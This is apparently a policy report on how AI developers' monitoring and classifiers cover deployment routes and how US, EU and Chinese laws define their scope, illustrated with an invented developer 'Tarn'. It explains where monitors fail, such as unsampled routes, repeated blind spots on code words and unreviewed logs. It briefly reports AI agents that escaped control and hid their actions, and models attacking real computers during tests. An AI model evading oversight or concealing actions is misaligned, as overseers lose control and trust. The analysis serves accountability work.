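As ai.rud.is points out, the policy also has no threshold for offensive cyber abilities, even though cyber incidents changed Anthropic's August risk assessment more than anything else did. Nor does the policy state what standard the cyber classifiers have to meet. Anthropic deals with cyber risk in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, according to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026).

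### Which deployments count

GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023. These frameworks differ in which uses of a model bring it under their rules.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover every publicly deployed model. They must cover an internal model only if Anthropic decides that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. Weapons risks don't trigger the rule, so Anthropic could leave out an internal model that was unusually good only at biology. Its February report went further than the rule requires and considered all its models.

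The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to important agents that only staff use if they substantially advance capability. It also applies when OpenAI changes how people can use an existing model, for example by allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, and the earlier assessment no longer fits. Models that reach the framework's "High" level need safeguards before deployment, and those at "Critical" also need them during development.

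The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a review of the safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical capability level. The company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

All three companies therefore count some internal use, but mainly because of what the model can do, not how many people can access it. OpenAI's rule about changed conditions comes closest to covering a case like Anthropic's feedback platforms, but someone at the company would still have to notice that the conditions had changed.

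### Adding up protection across routes

Once a developer has an inventory, it can put numbers in the cells. A simple measure of overall protection multiplies three numbers for each route and adds up the results:

$$C = \sum_i t_i \, f_i \, d_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the share of traffic on route $i$, $f_i$ is the fraction of that traffic the safeguard inspects, and $d_i$ is its detection rate, the share of inspected harmful exchanges it catches.

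Tarn's offline monitoring runs on three of its five routes. Suppose Tarn has the capacity to inspect only half of the traffic from the chat app and voice mode. It inspects all API traffic except the 20% that belongs to customers with zero data retention. The monitor is less accurate for voice because it works from transcripts. All the numbers are invented.

| Route | Share of traffic | Fraction inspected | Detection rate | Contribution |
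|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 60% | 50% | 90% | 27.0% |
| Voice mode | 10% | 50% | 70% | 3.5% |
| API | 20% | 80% | 90% | 14.4% |
| Cloud reseller | 9% | 0% | n/a | 0% |
| Internal research | 1% | 0% | n/a | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 44.9% |

Tarn could truthfully say that its monitoring runs on routes that carry 90% of its traffic, and that it catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it inspects in the chat app and the API. The monitoring would still miss more than half of all harmful exchanges.

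Tarn can also use the formula to decide what to improve. Inspecting all of the chat app's traffic would add 27 points. A monitor with a 99% detection rate in the chat app and the API would add only about four, as would extending the monitoring to half of the reseller's traffic.

These figures assume that harmful requests are spread across the routes in the same proportions as ordinary ones. If 40% of harmful requests went through the reseller and the rest kept the same proportions among the other routes, the total would fall from 44.9% to about 30%. Monitoring half of the reseller's traffic would then add 18 percentage points instead of four. Tarn doesn't know the true distribution, because it can't see harmful requests on the routes it doesn't inspect. It can at best calculate the total under several assumptions and publish those assumptions with the results.

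The measure can also be wrong within each route, because it assumes the inspected traffic is a random sample. Tarn will catch more than the formula predicts if it picks accounts that look risky, and less if the customers who insist on zero retention include more than their share of the people it's looking for.

### What a sample can catch

Inspecting 1% of traffic sounds close to useless, and for a single harmful exchange it is. But a project that takes many exchanges gives the monitor many chances. If the system inspects each exchange with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that it inspects at least one of $n$ exchanges is

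$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

| Exchanges in the project | Chance if 1% inspected | Chance if 10% inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 500 | 99% | More than 99.9% |

At a sampling rate of $p$, it takes about $3/p$ exchanges to have a 95% chance of inspecting at least one, or about 300 exchanges at a rate of 1%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable safeguard against the long weapons projects that Anthropic's classifiers target, provided the rate isn't too low. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives sampling rates for its internal traffic that range from 0.02% to 100%, depending on the kind of traffic and the monitor.

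A monitor can inspect a harmful exchange and still fail to recognise it as harmful. If it recognises 90% of the harmful exchanges it inspects, and its mistakes are independent, $p$ becomes $0.9p$ in the formula. For 100 exchanges with $p$ at 1%, the chance of catching the project falls from 63% to about 60%.

That small drop depends entirely on independence, which real systems often violate:

- **The system may sample accounts instead of exchanges.** If Tarn picks 1% of accounts and inspects everything they do, somebody with 100 exchanges has a 1% chance of being among them, not 63%. In return, Tarn sees the whole project when it does pick the right account, and that can make sense of exchanges that look innocent one at a time.
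- **Rates may differ between routes.** Suppose Tarn inspects 2% of exchanges on one route and none on another, and that the two carry equal traffic. The average is still 1%. But for people who stay on one route, the chance over 100 exchanges is 87% on the monitored route and zero on the other. That averages out at 43%.
- **The monitor may make the same mistake repeatedly.** If it doesn't understand a certain code word, it will probably miss the hundredth message that uses the word as well as the first.
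- **A single fault may affect everything at once.** A setting that stops a platform from recording flags does so for every exchange there, whatever the sampling rate.

A published sampling rate is therefore most useful together with the unit that the developer samples and the rate for each route.

### Ran, logged, blocked, reviewed

"Our classifier covers this traffic" might mean that the classifier ran, that the system logged the result, that the system blocked the exchange, or that somebody reviewed it. Any of these claims can be true without the next, though people often conflate them.

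Suppose Tarn sends 1,000 harmful test requests through its API, spread across customer accounts in the same way as real traffic.

| What happened to the requests (invented numbers) | Count | Why some dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier ran | 900 | Vetted accounts bypass it |
| The classifier flagged the request | 810 | It missed a tenth of those it read |
| The system blocked the request | 770 | For some accounts it flags but doesn't block |
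| The system logged the flag | 700 | Some contracts forbid storage |
| A person reviewed the flag | 70 | Reviewers have time for a tenth of the log |

Tarn could call any of these figures its coverage, and they range from 90% to 7%. Which one matters most depends on the harm. If a single answer could be dangerous, blocking matters most, and it works whether or not anyone reads the log. The log and the review matter more when Tarn can only recognise a harmful project from many exchanges.

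A developer can log a model's activity without promptly reviewing the logs. Anthropic's models attacked real computers during tests, and although the company had transcripts of the tests, it took about three months to notice the earliest incident, which happened in April 2026. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

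According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, eligible outside evaluators use the API with zero data retention, so Anthropic doesn't store the content. Testers have good reason to want this, since a developer that could read the test questions might train its models on them, even by accident. But the tester then has to keep the records, because Anthropic has none to search later.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's internal monitors flag records of agents' work, a filter removes false positives, and about 50 records a week go to researchers for manual review. That number alone doesn't show whether the right records get through. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* makes this point about Anthropic and OpenAI, the only companies its researchers knew had published anything on the subject. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attack transcripts (staged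 examples of misbehaviour), but not how many of those get past the later filters to a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this proves little if employees notice only obvious cases.

If a monitor flags 90% of staged attacks and the next filter discards 40% of those, only 54% reach a person. A company that published only the 90% figure would make its safeguards look much more effective than they are. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of staged attacks sent to human review and the fraction of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. Outsiders could use those two figures to repeat, for a real developer, much of the analysis in the tables above for Tarn.

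### What outside reviewers can check

Anyone with an account can test whether a public surface blocks a request. Outsiders can find some gaps in route coverage without the developer's help by sending the same request through the app, the API and a reseller. They usually can't tell whether the model or a classifier refused the request unless the product labels the refusal. They also can't reach internal routes or see whether the system logged a request or anyone read it.

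A reviewer with a confidentiality agreement can check more than one without. The evaluation group METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so it could judge whether the hidden passages supported the public conclusions. It also interviewed an Anthropic employee to check many of the company's claims. An interview can expose a misleading description but can't reveal gaps the employee doesn't know about.

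METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the dangers of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence it received, including an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating its research. METR wrote the updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version of the report. It depended on Anthropic for the non-public documents, and its review didn't cover the section on biological weapons. The feedback platforms were still running without their filters when the Risk Report came out.

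Reviewers can rely partly on their own measurements to assess capability claims. METR (2026) used its own measurements of Claude Opus 4.6, as well as confidential material, to assess a separate report on whether the model might commit sabotage. Reviewers have no similar way to measure from outside how much internal traffic a company monitors.

Anthropic's current policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would keep readers from judging the conclusions. The reviewers then see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect members of its board, may also request a review. thezvi notes that the Trust hadn't done so for the August report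 and thinks it should next time. Anthropic also commissions an outside check of its compliance about once a year, which covers procedure but not results. For example, the reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without learning whether a classifier ran on a reseller's servers.

To verify coverage, a reviewer would need to choose which routes to test, send requests through them and follow those requests into the logs and the review queue. Some results about internal monitoring might have to stay confidential. Anthropic described specific weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted August report, to keep the details out of search engines and training data. ai.rud.is considers that reasonable but still calls it a gap in transparency. A reviewer who had seen the details could at least tell the public whether the published summary was fair.

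## Whether the law attaches duties to the product, the model or the developer

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Laws are harder to change, but each must define what it regulates, and that definition largely determines which ways of accessing a model the law covers. California and China have rules for one type of product, companion chatbots. The European Union regulates the most capable models, and California and New York have laws for the companies that train such models.

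Suppose a developer called Tarn offers one model in three ways. It runs an app where people chat with an artificial friend, sells API access to other businesses, and has its own staff use the model as a research tool. Tarn has customers in California, New York and the EU, and had more than $500 million in revenue last year.

### California's definition of a companion chatbot

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". Three kinds of product fall outside the definition:

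- bots used only for customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance
- video game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm
- stand-alone voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship with the user or tend to provoke an emotional response

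The same model can therefore power one service that the law covers and another that it doesn't. If a phone company uses Tarn's model in a bot that only answers billing questions, the law doesn't apply to that bot, even though the model is just as capable of playing a devoted friend there.

General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. An analysis for the California Legislature contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT with Replika and Character.ai, which their makers market as companions. But the definition depends on what a system can do, and the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that, outside the exemptions, a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether the law covers it. Before the bill became law, Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it might also cover virtual assistants and the chatbots on company websites. An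 assistant that people use for both spreadsheets and comfort isn't "used only" for productivity, so its maker would be unwise to rely on the first exemption.

The law binds the operator, meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. Tarn is the operator of its own app. If one of its API customers builds a companion app, that customer is the operator and has to meet the duties. The law doesn't cover Tarn's research tool.

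An operator may not let the chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. This duty covers both typed and spoken conversations, which matters because chatbots have left out medical advice more often when speaking than when typing. The operator must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and the law explicitly requires this warning in the app, in the browser and in any other format that gives access to the platform.

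### The 2026 amendment for children

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 into law on September 10, 2026. Part of it is known as Adam's Law, after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT had given him information about methods. Their allegation is one reason lawmakers might not want to limit such rules to products sold as companions. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

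The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires an operator to determine each user's age by specified methods or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that is bad at telling children from adults can therefore comply by giving all its users those protections, though this means treating many adults like children.

Some of the protections apply across products. By default, a child may spend no more than two hours a day in total on the companion chatbots that one operator controls, so Tarn couldn't give children more time by launching a second app. Time spent on another company's chatbot doesn't count toward that limit, even if the company uses Tarn's model. Adam's Law also excludes chatbots that an employer offers only to its staff and contractors.

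SB 1119 deletes the older duties towards users whom the operator knows to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its requirements start on July 1. If the deletion takes effect in January, as the text suggests, operators will have fewer specific duties towards children for six months. The general suicide protocol stays in force throughout.

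In 2025 California Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a broader version of this approach. In his veto message, reproduced in another analysis for the California Legislature, he objected to "such broad restrictions on the use of conversational AI tools". Adam's Law is detailed and in places strict, but it still allows children to use the products.

### China's rules on emotional interaction

China's Interim Measures for human-like AI interaction services took effect on July 15, 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, five bodies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security. Besides protecting users, the measures aim to safeguard national security and the public interest, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

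The regulators narrowed the rules after consulting on a draft in December 2025 and January 2026. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*, the final version targets services that provide sustained emotional interaction and leaves out customer service bots and productivity tools. If Tarn offered its companion app to the public in China, the rules would presumably apply to the app but not to the same model in an office assistant. As in California, a general assistant that some users treat as a friend is the difficult case. China's test may be narrower than California's, since "sustained emotional interaction" seems to concern what the service provides, not everything it can do.

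### What the EU regulates as a model

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. Many of the duties for systems depend on what people use them for. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different systems, regardless of how its provider puts it on the market.

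Tarn therefore has duties for the model whether customers reach it through the app or the API. A customer that builds a tax assistant on the API is responsible for its own system but doesn't take over Tarn's duties for the model.

The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

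- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, its release or its use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

Article 55 doesn't mention classifiers or list the surfaces that need them. A provider can show compliance by following a voluntary code. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

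### Releases, integration and internal use in the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that it is relevant to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But providers still have to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software into which others will integrate the model, because that software can make a safeguard more or less effective. For example, a provider that knows its customers connect its model to laboratory equipment can't assess the model only as a chatbot.

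Signatories promise appropriate safety mitigations throughout the model's lifecycle. The appropriate mitigations depend partly on how they release the model, since only a company that keeps the model's weights private can rely on filters or widen access in stages. The code therefore allows different safeguards for different ways of releasing the model, as long as the resulting risk is acceptable. Signatories are also asked to describe to the EU's AI Office the versions of the model they offer or use, and how the safeguards differ between those versions, as they do between Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.

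The law is least clear on internal use. The code requires signatories to decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead with developing, releasing or using a model, and their reports must cover the model's use in building other models. Tarn sells its model, so the staff research tool is another use of a model that the Act already covers. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company might argue that the definition never covers a model it doesn't intend to sell, like Anthropic's "Model 2". The danger of such models and Article 55's mention of development count against that reading, but the text doesn't clearly settle the question.

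The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2, 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Tarn's turnover were €2 billion, its maximum fine would be €60 million.

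### Who counts as a frontier developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, both define their scope by company. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

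New York's text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. It counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Suppose Tarn used 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the first run and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning. The total is

$$8 \times 10^{25} + 3 \times 10^{25} = 1.1 \times 10^{26},$$

which puts Tarn over the line, though neither stage would have done so alone. The EU's presumption starts at a tenth of that threshold, so a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have been within the European rules but not the American ones.

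The RAISE Act has had two versions, so readers need to check which one a summary describes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). It is much closer to SB 53. A comparison on Mondaq still describes the first version, which selected developers by their spending on computation and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

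Both laws now concern catastrophic risk. New York defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, serious crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The definition covers risks from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes that California's does too.

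A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must explain how the developer applies mitigations, secures its unreleased weights, and reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. But the act doesn't set a minimum level of protection or require safeguards to run on every route.

New York can seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own framework, so specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. If Tarn promises a weapons classifier on every route and forgets one, it has probably violated the law, while a competitor that promises "appropriate safeguards" is in less danger. The act limits how vague a developer can be by requiring frameworks to describe the company's methods in detail, but nobody knows yet how strictly the state will read that requirement.

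### Internal use in the American developer laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat use inside the company as a separate source of risk. New York requires the framework to cover it, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the state, a large developer must also submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California imposes a similar duty. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York currently asks for each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter. If that deadline holds, the summary for January to March 2027 will be due by April 30.

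The model doesn't have to be for sale. "Model 2" would count as long as it was over the computing threshold and the company was large enough. However, the RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A product with users across the United States will almost certainly meet that test, but an internal model trained and used only in Texas may not.

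The duty is to summarise "any assessment", so the summary will also omit whatever the company missed in the assessment itself. Anthropic overlooked its contractors' feedback platforms entirely in its February 2026 risk assessment, so a summary of that assessment would have omitted them too. The state keeps these summaries confidential, which protects sensitive details but prevents outside researchers from pointing out a route the company missed.

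New York's law is unclear about contractors and testers. Giving a model to a third party normally counts as deploying it, and the company must then publish a transparency report. But the act excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, which probably covers feedback workers and outside testers. The act doesn't define internal use either, so a company could argue that these people are neither customers nor internal users. Developing a model through contractors is surely better read as part of the developer's own use, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes development. It would still help if the state confirmed this in its guidance.

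### What New York counts as an incident

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. The law firm Davis Polk lists this as a notable difference between the two states' laws. Under New York's law, developers must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

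The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied Tarn's weights, Tarn might have no duty under this provision to tell the state until somebody was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

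The escapes of July 2026 might have qualified under the last rule, because OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they had done, according to one of the researchers who discussed the escapes. Anthropic's missing biology filter almost certainly wouldn't have qualified, because no known harm followed. The 72 hours begin only when the developer concludes that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so, which means the law can't make a company notice a breach any sooner.

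### Tarn under all three designs

| Law | Companion app | API | Internal research tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot laws | Covered, with Tarn as operator | Only if a customer builds a companion chatbot; the customer is the operator | Outside |
| China's rules, for services offered there | Covered | Depends on the customer's service | Apparently outside |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Model covered | Model covered | Covered as a use of a model on the market; unclear if Tarn never releases the model |
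| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Covered for catastrophic risk | Covered for catastrophic risk | Covered, with regular summaries to the state |

Only the companion app is covered in every row, but the harms covered vary. If its voice mode fails to refer a suicidal teenager to a crisis line, California's companion chatbot law applies directly. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply, because one death is far below their threshold, and the EU's rules on systemic risk don't fit this case well either.

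Suppose Tarn forgets to connect its weapons classifier to the API. The companion chatbot law doesn't apply, since the API isn't a companion chatbot and the law doesn't cover weapons. The Commission could ask whether Tarn's remaining safeguards are adequate. New York could act if the classifier was part of Tarn's published framework. If Tarn makes the same mistake on the internal tool, New York's law still applies in the same way, and the EU's probably does too.

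If a small start-up downloads an open model and builds a companion app on it, SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't bind the start-up, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. Article 55 binds the model's provider if the model is capable enough, but the provider can't control what happens on the start-up's servers. California's product law applies to the start-up from its first user in the state. For open models, a rule attached to the service can therefore cover a company whose use of the model the developer can't control.

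### Which design is easiest to check

An inspector with a phone can check compliance with much of a product law. She can open the app, pretend to be in distress, and see whether it mentions a crisis line, then repeat the test by voice and in the browser. Starting in July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The state will still need tests, because that figure won't show how many users should have received a referral and didn't.

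Injured users can also sue under SB 243 for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation. If Tarn negligently left a required protection out of its app and this affected 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million. New York's RAISE Act has a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, though it concerns far worse harms. Private citizens can't sue under that act.

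Nobody outside the company can check internal use in the same way. Officials depend on what the developer submits and on reports from insiders, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation. Audits could help, but an auditor who only compares practice with the company's own framework would miss any route that the framework left out. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a similar Illinois law, SB 315, adds independent compliance audits and takes effect at the start of 2027.

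### What each design burdens

Product rules burden unrelated uses the least. A company that uses Tarn's model to sort invoices doesn't need a suicide protocol, and a rule for companion chatbots wouldn't require one. The drawback is that lawmakers have to recognise a harmful kind of product before they can define it, and they have to write a definition that a company can't avoid by calling its companion an assistant. California's capability test makes evasion harder, but it leaves companies that offer ordinary assistants unsure whether the law covers them.

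Rules that attach duties to the model don't need to name every product, because the duty applies wherever customers use the model. That suits weapons and cyber attacks, which a person can pursue through almost any interface. But if Tarn puts a biology filter on every route to satisfy Article 55, the filter's usual drawbacks affect every customer, including one who only sorts invoices. The European rules require acceptable risk but not identical filters, so Tarn could instead run a lighter check on low-risk services or open a vetted route for biologists. It would have to justify the difference, which is extra work but reasonable for a company of its size.

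Developer rules are the only ones here that clearly cover a powerful model before anybody can buy it. They also spare small firms, since few companies can afford to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But computation is a rough measure of danger. A specialised biology model trained with a fraction of that amount isn't covered, both because it is below the threshold and because it isn't general-purpose. New York requires a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue to publish a basic report on each new model and to report incidents, but not to publish a framework or submit summaries of its internal risks.

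A state can combine these designs. New York already has a separate law for AI companions, and in October 2026 Hochul signed another, effective June 2027, that restricts how chatbots may behave with minors. Tarn's companion app would have to comply with those laws as well as the RAISE Act. A state that wanted the crisis referral in the app and some oversight of the research tool would need at least two kinds of law, because no single definition in force today covers both.
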